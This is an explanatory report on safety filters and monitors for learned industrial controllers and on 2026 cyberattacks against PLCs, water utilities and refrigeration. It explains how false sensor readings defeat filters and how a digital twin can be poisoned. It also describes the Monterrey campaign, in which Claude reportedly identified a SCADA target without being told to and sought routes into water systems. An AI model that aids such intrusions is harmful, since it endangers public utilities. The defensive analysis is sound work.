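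Suppose two pumps keep a machine cool. At least one must always run, but each pump can run for at most four minutes at a time and must then rest for two. If the controller starts both pumps together, the shield has to stop one of them after two minutes, although neither has reached its limit. If both ran for a third minute, neither would be available in the fifth, and a check covering only the next minute would miss this.

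Shields of this kind need a known model and a small or discrete set of states, according to *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026). A refinery with hundreds of continuous temperatures and pressures has too many possible states to list, unlike a system of two pumps.

A predictive filter avoids the list by checking one proposal at a time. It simulates the proposed action followed by a recovery plan, and accepts the action only if the whole path stays within the limits. If the tank level is 9.2 metres and the learned controller proposes a rise of 0.2, the filter calculates a level of 9.4 metres after the action and 9.6 after another minute, while the valve closes and water still flows at the same rate, so it accepts the proposal. A rise of 0.5 would lead to 9.7 and then 10.2, so the filter rejects it and carries out the recovery plan from the previous step. That plan is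 still valid because the filter checked it before accepting the previous action.

The predictive filter lets the learned controller operate at 9.2 metres, whereas the Simplex monitor would have closed the valve long before that point. The filter also does not require a recovery controller verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their case studies, neural-network controllers kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

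All of this depends on the simulation being accurate. If a second pipe, missing from the model, also feeds the tank, the filter will accept actions from which the system cannot recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that filters which optimise during operation can also chatter, rapidly changing commands back and forth. Chattering wears out valves and pumps.

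### A barrier around the tank

A control barrier function is a formula that measures how far the process is from its limit. For the tank, it can be the remaining margin

h = 10 − level

The filter allows the learned controller to use at most a fixed fraction of this margin at each step. If the fraction is one half, the rule is

h(k+1) ≥ 0.5 h(k)

When the controller proposes an action that breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that doesn't. At a level of 9 metres, the margin below the 10-metre limit is 1 metre, so the level may rise by at most half of that, 0.5 metres. The next two rises may then be at most 0.25 and 0.125 metres. The level can get closer and closer to 10 metres but never passes it. Far from the limit, the filter rarely interferes.

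Now suppose the sensor reads 1 metre too low, and the controller always uses its full allowance.

| Step | Level with a correct sensor (m) | True level with the faulty sensor (m) | Faulty reading (m) | Rise the filter allows with the faulty sensor (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 10 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9.875 | 10.75 | 9.75 | 0.125 |

The filter applies its rule correctly at every step, but the tank is full after one step and over its limit after two. The true level approaches 11 metres. A constant error in the reading shifts the barrier by the same amount, whichever fraction the designer chose.

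The rule tolerates errors in the valve much better. If the valve lets in 50% more water than the filter expects, each step uses 75% of the true margin instead of half, and the level still stays below 10 metres. The level exceeds the limit only if the valve delivers more than twice the expected amount. With a fraction of 90% instead of one half, an excess of just over 11% would be enough. A smaller fraction therefore protects against a wrong model but slows filling, and it does not protect against a wrong sensor.

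An attacker who can falsify the level reading doesn't need to disable the filter, because the filter accepts almost any command when the reading is low enough. Researchers have begun to study this directly. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026), a paper on how far such attacks can push a state estimate, cites a 2024 conference paper on the "stealthy deactivation" of safety filters.

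### Safety instrumented systems and mechanical limits

A safety instrumented system can prevent this overflow if it has its own sensor and its own valve. With the faulty sensor, the level rises by a metre per minute. If the safety system starts closing its valve when its own reading exceeds 9.5 metres, and the valve takes 20 seconds to close, the level rises by at most another 0.33 metres and stops at about 9.83 metres. The safety system doesn't need a model of the learned controller, and the false reading doesn't affect it because it uses a separate sensor.

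The drawback is that the safety system stops the process instead of correcting the command, and restarting a chemical plant can take much longer than stopping it. An attacker can also interrupt production by repeatedly pushing the process over the threshold that triggers a shutdown. Help Net Security mentions this possibility for AI-generated setpoints that change faster than the process can absorb.

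Mechanical protection removes the software as well. An overflow pipe at 9.9 metres drains the tank without reading a sensor, and a float can close a valve through a lever. A mechanical interlock can keep two valves from being open at once by blocking one of the handles. These devices have no network connection to attack, but they can stick, clog or corrode, so someone has to inspect them. An overflow pipe also has to be wide enough for the largest inflow. Not every limit has a mechanical equivalent, since no simple float responds to the wrong acidity or a slow loss of efficiency.

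The tank shows what each safeguard takes for granted.

| Safeguard | What it takes for granted | What happens when that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A true reading, a working switch and a valve that closes in one minute | A valve that takes two minutes lets the level reach 11 m |
| Shield | A complete list of states and correct rules for the equipment | A pump that needs three minutes of rest is missing when its turn comes |
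| Predictive filter | A model that includes every inflow | An unmodelled pipe fills the tank during the recovery |
| Barrier function | A true reading and a valve that roughly follows commands | A reading 1 m too low moves the limit to 11 m |
| Safety instrumented system | An untampered sensor and logic of its own, and time to act | A valve that takes 60 seconds instead of 20 lets the level reach 10.5 m |
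| Overflow pipe | A clear pipe of sufficient width | The tank overflows despite the pipe |

### When the safeguard fails with the controller

A safeguard helps most when it shares no causes of failure with the controller. If the barrier filter had its own correct level sensor, it would have read 9 metres and allowed a rise of 0.5, whatever the controller's sensor showed. But if both readings pass through the same network switch, an attacker who controls the switch can falsify both.

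Shared design errors defeat redundancy in the same way, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes them as common in learned components. Using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor reduces this risk. In the tank, foam or a single software bug would be unlikely to affect both an ultrasonic sensor above the water and a pressure gauge at the bottom.

Engineers also have to look for links that a diagram of the control loop does not show. The controller and the safety system may take their configuration from the same engineering laptop or accept the same maintenance account. NIST notes that some newer products combine ordinary control and safety in one device. The Triton attack showed that attackers can reach a safety system even when it is nominally separate.

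The switch needs protection. If the monitor runs as an ordinary program on the same computer as the learned controller, an intruder on that computer could skip the check or change its limits. Designers can put the monitor on a separate computer or in a protected part of the same processor.

### CyFence and protected execution

*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Many processors can run a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory and code ordinary programs cannot alter. CyFence puts the controller's inputs and approved parameters there, along with a check on its output and instructions for what to do when the check fails. The controller stays outside because moving it inside would add code to verify and updates to accept. The researchers consider this a particular problem for controllers that use machine learning.

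The check first confirms that the controller has responded in time. It then compares the process's behaviour with two curves that converge on the setpoint. A stable linear loop should stay between these curves, and engineers can calculate them from the design before the controller goes into service. If the process moves outside the curves, a second controller with no network connection takes over.

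The idea was tested on a simulated car braking from 35 to 5 metres per second. The car's anti-lock brake limits skidding by holding wheel slip near a target of 0.12. The attacker could change the controller's gains, target or output.

| Target slip | Time to detection | Braking distance without CyFence | Braking distance with CyFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | – | 62.87 m | 62.87 m |
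| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 63.63 m | 63.56 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 71.87 m | 64.20 m |
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 90.68 m | 63.87 m |

With CyFence in place, the middle of the three attacks added most to the braking distance. It took longer to detect than the crudest attack and did more damage per second than the mildest. An attacker who knew how detection time and damage varied would therefore look for a value in between, and the three targets in the table may not include the worst one. The altered gains in the experiments were also far from subtle, at about 6 to 59 times their normal values.

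Longari and colleagues measured the delay by running the protected code on a development board. Each pass through the loop took 27 microseconds longer when the board looked up the curves in a table and 502 microseconds longer when it calculated them. The brake controller repeats its loop every 5 milliseconds, so CyFence uses 0.5% or 10% of the available time. They call both delays negligible, but a controller that already needed 95% of its cycle would have time only for the table lookup.

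CyFence assumes that the sensor data arriving over the car's network are true, so it would accept a correct response to a false wheel speed. The test also used a conventional PID controller, and the curves come from linear control theory. Before CyFence could be used with a learned controller that deliberately moves its setpoint every few minutes, someone would have to derive suitable limits.

*Context-dependent* tested another Simplex design on hardware by putting a learned controller in charge of a path-following robot and injecting faults. The robot stayed safe, and the decision to switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than 10% of the control period. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for systems of this size. But randomly chosen faults are an easier test than an attacker who picks the state in which switching comes too late.

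### BALLAST and a twin that can be wrong

Security measures can disturb the plant they protect. Moving target defence, for example, keeps changing the network addresses of the plant's computers so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. A badly timed change can delay a command and leave a valve in the wrong position.

BALLAST checks each network address change against a digital twin, a model that runs alongside the plant and predicts its behaviour. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues trained the twin, a neural network, on five days of normal records from SWaT, a water treatment testbed. A shield rejects the change and keeps the current addresses if the predicted tank levels or acidity, with a safety margin, would go outside their alarm limits, or if the change would take more than 50 milliseconds to install.

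The researchers compared BALLAST with other schemes in 50 runs of 30 minutes each. They used an emulated network and a simulator of the water plant, not the physical testbed. An attacker probed the network for live addresses.

| Defence | Violations of the acidity limits, all runs | Error in holding the acidity setpoint | Probes that reached a live address |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.042 | 99.5% |
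| New addresses every 60 seconds, no check | 16 | 1.920 | 35.2% |
| RL-MTD, an earlier learned scheme | 5 | 0.920 | 12.4% |
| BALLAST | 0 | 0.048 | 14.8% |

BALLAST kept almost all of the earlier scheme's security benefit with almost none of the disturbance. The violation count is weaker evidence than it looks, because if two equally good schemes had five violations between them, each in a separate run, one scheme would have all five about 6% of the time. The researchers calculate that zero violations in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%. The difference in setpoint error is much clearer.

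The delay also stayed within its budget. The 99th-percentile delays for every stage, from prediction to installation, add up to 37.1 milliseconds. This total probably overstates the slowest cases, since all stages would have to be slow at once, but the team measured the complete path only on a powerful workstation.

An attacker can also target the twin. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues let an attacker poison up to 10% of the records used to retrain it. Without further protection, the poisoned twin approved an action that led outside the safe limits in 78.5% of 100 trials. They then added a second check, based on physics, that the change in a tank's volume matches the water flowing in minus the water flowing out. The attack still succeeded in 12.1% of trials.

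The physics check has the same gap as the residual test for power grids. An attacker who changes the level reading and the records of the valve and pump together can keep the balance intact, and BALLAST does not cover that case. It also does not inspect control commands. An intruder who already knows a PLC's real address can open a valve as easily as before, so a plant would need a command filter as well as BALLAST.

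### Regaining control after an attack

After blocking a bad command, the system still needs a way to continue, and one option is to identify compromised sensors and stop using them. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) combines alerts from several detectors to estimate which sensors an attacker has compromised. When two explanations remain plausible, the controller makes a small, deliberate movement that should produce a different response under each. It then ignores the suspect sensors and continues with the rest.

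On an inverted pendulum, a standard laboratory problem in which a controller balances a rod upright, this method clearly outperformed methods that discount outlying readings or rely on predictions. The advantage was largest in long attacks, which makes sense because predictions become less accurate the longer a controller relies on them. The method needs enough uncompromised sensors to control the process after switching the others off. It also requires test movements, which a plant operator may be reluctant to make near a limit.

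Designers can also make a controller depend less on its most exposed sensor. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports a simulation of a four-tank process in which one level reading becomes false after 125 seconds. The redesigned controller was an improvement overall, but it made one of the two control inputs less robust to the attack while making the other more robust.

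When the controller's software is compromised, a backup computer can take over. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes BFT++, in which the backup discards the malicious input before processing commands. Nothing controls the plant during the handover, so its inertia has to keep it within safe limits. A tank with a metre of margin, rising at 0.1 metres a minute, can go ten minutes without control, while a drone may have less than a second.

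### Taking over by hand

Operators often name a person as the last safeguard. A person can notice things that no designer foresaw. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that human operators noticed 20% of the incidents in a SANS survey. But a manual takeover takes time, has limited capacity and needs maintenance.

The delay consists of noticing the alarm, deciding whether it is real, finding the right action and waiting for the equipment to respond. If these take 60, 120, 30 and 60 seconds, the total is four and a half minutes. If the level in a tank is one metre below overflowing and rises by 0.1 metres a minute, the operator has enough time. At one metre a minute, the tank overflows before the operator has finished checking the alarm. For fast processes, an automatic fallback must make the plant safe before the human one can begin.

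A high alarm load lengthens the delay. Suppose an upset produces 30 alarms in ten minutes and an operator needs one minute for each. When the last alarm arrives, 20 are still waiting, so the operator reaches it about 20 minutes later. If that alarm concerns the tank, nobody looks at it in time. An attacker can cause this delay by triggering harmless alarms first. Sorting alarms by urgency helps if the readings used for sorting are correct.

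Manual operation also takes many people. If each valve needs attention every 15 minutes and each adjustment takes two minutes, one operator can look after seven valves. A plant with 35 valves needs five operators on every shift, in addition to anyone dealing with the attack. Staff might manage this for an afternoon by working overtime, but not for several days.

A staffing plan may not show whether operators still have the skill to take over from a learned controller. Before the learned controller at Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the column's two valves about every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year if the column ran continuously. Each adjustment also showed an operator how the column responds to rain or a change in feed. The better the controller works, the fewer chances staff have to learn to run the column without it. After more than four years of automatic control, a recent hire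 may never have run it through a storm. This is a risk rather than a finding, because the published accounts do not say whether operators there still practise.

### The 15% who could keep going for two days

Few plants appear ready to run by hand for long. *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, written by Jason Christopher and presented by the SANS Institute on 10 November 2026, asked whether sites could keep critical operations running by hand for over 48 hours. Only 15% of respondents said they fully could, 34% said they could in part, and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% presumably said they could not or gave no answer.

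The 696 respondents assessed their own sites, and SANS did not test any of them. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and Hinton points out that several of them sell tools that monitor industrial networks. The 40% who did not know are perhaps the more useful result, because someone at a site that had practised recently would probably know.

The question was also about a larger failure than the loss of a learned controller. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure* (2026) gives the condition as safe production without centralised SCADA or a distributed control system (the equivalent for a single large site). If the chiller plants lost only their learned controller, the old automatic rules would take over and nobody would have to operate valves by hand. The 15% therefore doesn't measure how many plants could manage without AI. It does apply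 to an attack that disables both the learned controller and its automatic fallback.

Other SANS Institute surveys report higher percentages for less demanding capabilities. In a water-sector survey, 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without their central systems, with no mention of 48 hours. In a 2023 survey, 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for reduced or manual operation. The difference does not show a decline since 2023, because practising a plan is easier than running safely for two days.

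Senior executives were more confident. In a smaller survey that SANS ran alongside the main one, all of them expected production to continue if an attacker compromised the company's office IT, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. According to Help Net Security, only 58% of their planning exercises required plant managers, engineers or operators to attend. Christopher told Infosecurity Magazine, in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026), that what happens after an alarm "comes down to rehearsal". Of the practitioners, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response to an incident or create a severe risk.

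A plant can build such rehearsals into its normal schedule. Luo and colleagues ran the chiller plants on the old rules every other day for their measurements, which also confirmed each time that the fallback still worked. Running on the old rules one day a month would give up only about 3% of the energy saving. A day of manual operation takes more labour and does more harm to product quality, so it needs a quiet period and extra staff, but an operator who has never tried it cannot know how long the plant could keep running that way.

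## How attackers have reached industrial controllers

In July 2026, attackers interfered with controllers at water utilities in at least 12 US states, and staff at some utilities had to run the equipment by hand. Plant owners have traditionally assumed that outsiders can't reach a control network, and that anyone who does needs rare expertise to do harm. The first assumption was already in doubt by 2010.

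### Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, got into the control systems of Iranian nuclear centrifuges and used them to destroy the machines. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* names the US and Israel as its developers. The centrifuge plant had no internet connection, so the malware probably arrived on a portable drive. While it damaged the centrifuges, it showed operators readings recorded during normal operation, a technique much like the replay attack that Teixeira and colleagues later staged with water tanks. After Stuxnet, owners could no longer assume that a plant without an internet connection was isolated, or that normal readings on a screen meant the process was running normally.

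Triton, malware discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the controllers of a safety instrumented system. Those controllers shut the plant down, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake, and the investigation of the shutdown uncovered the intrusion. Triton showed that a safety system can itself be a target. But both attacks required detailed knowledge of particular equipment, so the assumption that such attacks require rare expertise still looked sound.

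### Controllers open to the internet

In 2026 many attackers did not have to cross an isolated network to reach controllers. The FBI and six other US agencies published the advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) in April and updated it in July. It describes a group linked to Iran that had disrupted PLCs since at least March. The PLCs were directly reachable from the internet, and the group connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software. Its targets included local governments, waterworks and energy companies.

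The attackers copied program files from the PLCs and changed or deleted parts of them. They also altered the values on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could become unsafe without warning staff. At one site, the attackers kept part of the ordinary control program but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Unlike the Triton attackers, they did not have to reach a separate safety system, because they could disable protective logic by changing the PLC's own program.

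The agencies confirm operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but give no names or amounts. They had previously reported similar attacks by CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which compromised at least 75 devices in a campaign that began in November 2023.

ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research on the CyberAv3ngers group by Unit 42, part of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. The group spent 18 months preparing to tamper with several makers' controllers, but never needed a previously unknown software flaw to get in. Access was therefore easy, but rewriting a control program without stopping the plant still took preparation.

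Many other devices are just as easy to find. VPN Central's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs* reports a count of exposed devices by Censys, a company that scans the internet. Many of them seem to be in the field and connected through cellular modems. The count covers devices an attacker could try to reach, whether or not anyone has breached them.

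### The attacks on US water systems

The first public reports of the July attacks came from Minnesota, where attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July. In an alert three days later, CISA (2026) said attackers had changed PLC passwords to lock out the operators and network addresses to disconnect the devices. Neither step requires knowledge of water treatment. Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states*, calls the hacks "not complicated" because the PLCs were online and vulnerable.

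There is no reliable count of the victims. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, cites an industry coalition that puts the number at hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. CISA said over 100 internet-exposed systems were targeted in July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. The think tank CSIS's tally of public reports includes 51 attacks in five states, 36 of them in Minnesota, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026).

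These figures may count different things, since one utility can have many controllers. In Plymouth, Minnesota, for example, officials found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Some attacks may also be missing from every count, because no federal rule requires local utilities to report them, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. A targeted system did not necessarily stop working.

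The confirmed effects varied. Two of the accounts in the table come from NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Place | Confirmed effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | A pump stopped | Staff restored the flow within about two hours; residents used stored water |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Compromised PLCs at 16 sites | Staff disconnected the PLCs from the cellular network and worked manually |
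| Clayton County, Georgia | Pressure fell, and officials told customers to boil water | The utility restored service within hours |
| New Jersey, two utilities | Staff lost remote monitoring or control | Staff worked manually; customers noticed no interruption |

The FBI also reported flooding at some utilities. No one reported contamination, though a Minnesota police memo obtained by Lyngaas described loss of pressure and possible contamination as the attackers' likely aim.

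These recoveries don't show that the utilities could have run by hand for long. Braham's water tower usually holds two days' supply, so staff could repair the plant before customers lost water. CISA mentions "sustained manual operations" elsewhere but doesn't say how long they lasted. The attacks were also easy to notice because operators couldn't log in. Altered values on a screen, like those in the FBI's cases, could have gone unnoticed for longer.

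US officials suspected Iran but had not formally attributed the attacks to it by late August. Minnesota officials were not sure that one group had carried out all the attacks. A group calling itself APT Iran claimed responsibility for those in Minnesota, but it also made larger claims about power grids and telecommunications. Such groups benefit from publicity whether or not their claims are true.

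### Changed settings in French refrigerators

In France, the attackers targeted refrigeration, which leaves less time for repairs. On the night of 11 October 2026, they took over the controllers at about 700 sites, mostly supermarkets, and set the defrosting temperatures high. The French government's account, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), reports large losses of stock and at least 15 fires. A simultaneous attack on several small hydroelectric plants had moderate effects.

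Defrost settings control how refrigeration equipment periodically warms its cooling coils to melt accumulated ice. The attackers therefore did their damage through the parameter channel, although no language model was involved.

NDTV reports that temperatures in European grocery refrigerators reached 49 °C. No grocery refrigerator needs to run that hot, so a fixed temperature limit that nobody could change remotely might have prevented much of the damage.

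France attributes the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guard Corps that US agencies equate with CyberAv3ngers. The attackers' servers had also carried out reconnaissance of other industrial equipment, using the unit's known methods, and a propaganda outlet associated with the unit publicised the attack. Investigators also found traces of Farsi, which an impostor could fake more easily than the other evidence. Iran routinely denies such operations and had not responded to the accusation when *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) was published.

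A second wave in early November hit refrigeration in at least 11 European countries, including at three sites of France's national blood service. The French report doesn't attribute this wave to anyone. Food also spoiled in shops on US military bases during the summer, but the Pentagon has not confirmed that a cyberattack was the cause, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

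Some effects lasted longer than one night. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, reports that a British power plant was out of service for four days. In testimony quoted by Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage". That description fits most of the water cases in the table, but not the losses in France. The damage from an easy attack depends largely on how much time operators have to respond before the process is affected.

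### Preparation with AI-generated scripts

Attackers may spend months on reconnaissance before they disrupt a plant. According to CERT-FR, Shahid Kaveh surveyed Schneider Electric controllers on a large scale in April 2026, including in France. Six months later, the October attack hit Schneider equipment at the hydroelectric plants. But reconnaissance alone doesn't prove that an attack will follow, or that one would succeed.

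NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory by five US agencies, describes activity at this earlier stage. Unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to gain access to Siemens PLCs. The agencies judge that the attackers were probably studying their targets and developing the ability to disrupt them later. They list equipment damage and injuries among the possible consequences, but report no confirmed disruption from this activity.

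The agencies report that the attackers also wrote data to controllers, possibly to test their abilities or prepare for later attacks. The targeted models include controllers designed for safety functions. Triton required a specialised effort against one plant's safety system, while the Siemens attackers could build their scripts from public information and freely available software.

The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working tools of this kind. They give no measurements, such as how long the same work takes without AI. The claim is plausible because adapting a script to another device is routine programming, which AI models do well. But an attacker with a script that can write to a PLC still needs to know which value would overflow a tank and how to hide the overflow from the operators.

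### The attempt on a water utility in Monterrey

Attackers have also used AI to help find a way from an office network to a plant. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* summarises an analysis by Dragos and Gambit Security of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations in 2025 and 2026. One victim was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The unidentified attackers used commercially available models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, to explore the utility's office systems, develop tools and try to obtain credentials.

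According to Dragos, Claude identified a SCADA and industrial gateway platform as a potentially critical target without being told to look for one, then searched for routes from the office network to the water infrastructure. The attempt to enter the control network failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had compromised the operational systems. WaterWorld does not report why the attempt failed.

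The AI models made known methods of attacking industrial systems faster to use but produced no new ones, and the attackers refined their tools almost in real time. Recognising which computer leads to the pumps used to take some knowledge of industrial systems, so the case weakens the assumption that attackers need such expertise, even though the intrusion failed. It also supports separating networks, since entering the office network did not give the attackers control of the water.

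Dragos sells security products for industrial networks, so it gains when utilities worry about such attacks. This makes its finding that the attempt failed more credible, since a successful attack would have been better advertising. The claim that AI made the intruders much faster deserves more caution, because nobody can observe how quickly the same people would have worked without AI.

The confirmed disruptions of 2026 can be explained without AI. CISA attributes the water attacks to exposed devices, and CERT-FR says Shahid Kaveh has had scripts for controlling several makers' equipment since at least June 2024. AI may increase the number of attacks more than the severity of the worst one. For example, a specialist who needs two days to prepare for each utility would need 200 working days to prepare for 100 of them. If AI reduced the preparation to an hour per utility, the same work would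 take less than three weeks.

### Learned controllers as targets

None of these advisories and incident accounts describes an attack on a learned controller, but that does not show that learned controllers are safe from attack. The attackers changed PLC programs, passwords, displays and refrigeration settings. The attacks on learned policies described earlier took place in simulations and laboratories.

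Few plants give a learned component direct control, so attackers who choose plants without regard to AI would rarely encounter one. If 1% of utilities had a learned controller and attackers picked 100 utilities at random, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 100 had one. If 5% had one, the chance would be only 0.6%, and finding no case would be stronger evidence about what attackers prefer.

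Attackers also had little reason to attack a learned policy. Finding a small change in the readings that misleads a neural network takes more work than logging in to a PLC that has no password. As owners close off the exposed PLCs, such attacks could become more attractive. A victim might never recognise one, because the result would look like poor training or a drifting sensor.

Protecting neural networks would have prevented none of the confirmed attacks. A learned controller depends on the same PLCs for its readings and commands, so anyone who can rewrite a PLC's program can falsify the readings it receives or discard the commands it sends. Keeping those PLCs off the internet therefore protects the learned controller too, and should come first unless the learned controller adds a new connection of its own.

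### Connections made for AI

A learned controller can require new connections to the plant. If it runs on a vendor's cloud computers, readings have to leave the plant and setpoints have to come back. Retraining requires a store of plant data, often outside the control network, and a way to install the new model. The vendor's engineers usually want remote access as well, to diagnose odd behavior. These needs are reasonable, but each can give an intruder a route that did not exist when the plant ran on local rules.

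Vendor access has already been a problem without AI. CISA found that the July attackers were also targeting cellular modems installed by operators, vendors or integrators. Some of these modems may be missing from the utility's records and routine security scans. NSA warns that owners may not realise their PLCs are exposed when an outside company has remote access. A shared account makes this worse, because if a vendor maintains 200 plants with a single password, someone who steals it can reach all 200.

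CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about pooled plant data, which give an attacker knowledge of the plants but not access to their controllers. In the FBI's cases, the attackers copied the PLC program files before altering them. An attacker would find the same kind of material in a central store of many plants' logs, limits and control programs, without having to break into any of the plants.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for the new connection. Dave Williams of the security company Elisity told Greig that in most facilities, the chillers and power systems belong to the facilities team and the network belongs to the chief information officer. A learned chiller controller needs both the equipment and the network. A government watchdog found that only 7 of the 22 US civilian agencies it reviewed had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices, and an agency without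 a full list is unlikely to notice an added modem.

### Sending data out without letting commands in

Many AI components need data from the plant but don't have to send anything back, so an owner can connect them through a one-way gateway. A typical gateway has a light source on the plant side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other side, so no signal can travel back. An intruder who takes over the outside computer can read the data it receives but can't send a command through the gateway. The NSA recommends such gateways, where appropriate, for connections to historians, the databases that store a plant's past readings.

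Push-based transfer is cheaper than a physical one-way gateway but less strict. The plant starts every connection and sends its data out, while a firewall refuses connections started from outside. Someone scanning the internet then finds no PLC to log in to, which would have blocked the route used in many of the July attacks. But these connections still carry replies, so an intruder who controls the outside server could send a reply that exploits a flaw in the program that reads it. A physical one-way gateway prevents that as well.

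The right connection depends on the component's job.

| Job of the AI component | What has to enter the plant | Connection that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faults or predicting maintenance from outside | Nothing; staff receive the alert separately | One-way gateway |
| Proposing settings that an operator types in, as in the trial period at Yokkaichi | Nothing over the network | One-way gateway, with a person carrying the answer |
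| Controlling the plant from a computer inside it | A new model from time to time | One-way gateway for the logs; tested models enter separately |
| Controlling the plant from the cloud | Setpoints at every step | Two-way link that accepts only a few checked numbers |

A cloud control link can still be restricted to a few values. If the chiller controller ran outside the plant, a small program at the boundary could accept its twelve outputs every five minutes, check each against its permitted range, and discard everything else. An intruder in the vendor's systems could then request 52°F water when the building needed 45°F, but could not use that link to rewrite a PLC's program or disable an alarm.

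With one-way transfer, the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it may have to send everything twice. If 1% of messages go missing independently of each other, sending two copies leaves about 1 message in 10,000 missing. Remote maintenance also becomes harder, and an engineer may have to travel to the plant. This makes it tempting to install a modem for emergencies, which would bypass the gateway.

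A gateway also does not protect against data that were false before they left the plant, or against the theft of data afterwards. It does not stop malware carried in on a portable drive, as probably happened with Stuxnet. Operators have to bring in new models for a learned controller, and if they use a drive, it needs the same checks as a network connection.

Some PLCs have a physical switch that offers further protection. The FBI and its partner agencies advise owners of Rockwell Automation devices to set it to "run", and Cybersecurity Dive explains that staff should change the position only when they install or update software. This advice would conflict with one proposed use of AI, in which an agent rewrites control logic while the plant is running. The PLC would need to accept program changes at any time, so the owner would have to leave the switch in a less protected position.

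## Guidance, law and the operator's responsibility

The advice to keep a PLC's switch in the "run" position is not legally binding, and neither is most of what governments have published about AI in industrial plants. Binding rules cover the North American power grid and, from December 2027, some AI systems in European infrastructure. Elsewhere, general safety law applies, but the operator mostly decides how much authority to give a learned controller.

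### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote the most detailed official guidance with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under its four principles, owners should understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use makes sense in their plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and a way to fail safely.

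The agencies want owners to check first whether an established technology would meet the need. Their worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying it, the owner specifies the required results (25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs), a limit on network capacity, and a low rate of false alarms. An owner who did this for a learned controller would also have to choose in advance the baseline for measuring the energy saving.

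The agencies advise owners to limit, but not necessarily avoid, active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues chose setpoints every five minutes, so a person approving each one would have made 288 decisions a day, nearly all of them routine. It would be more practical for people to approve new models, limits and control logic, and let checked setpoints through automatically. The agencies also recommend thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control.

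They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can produce plausible but false information. Under this advice, a language model could still draft a maintenance plan, but it should not decide whether an alarm justifies a shutdown.

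The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. It could still matter after an accident, because a court or an insurer might ask why an operator ignored the published advice of nine agencies.

### What the industrial standards demand

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Under these standards, the operator divides a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and defines the permitted connections between zones, called conduits. The boundary check described earlier, which lets through only the chiller controller's twelve outputs, would guard one such conduit.

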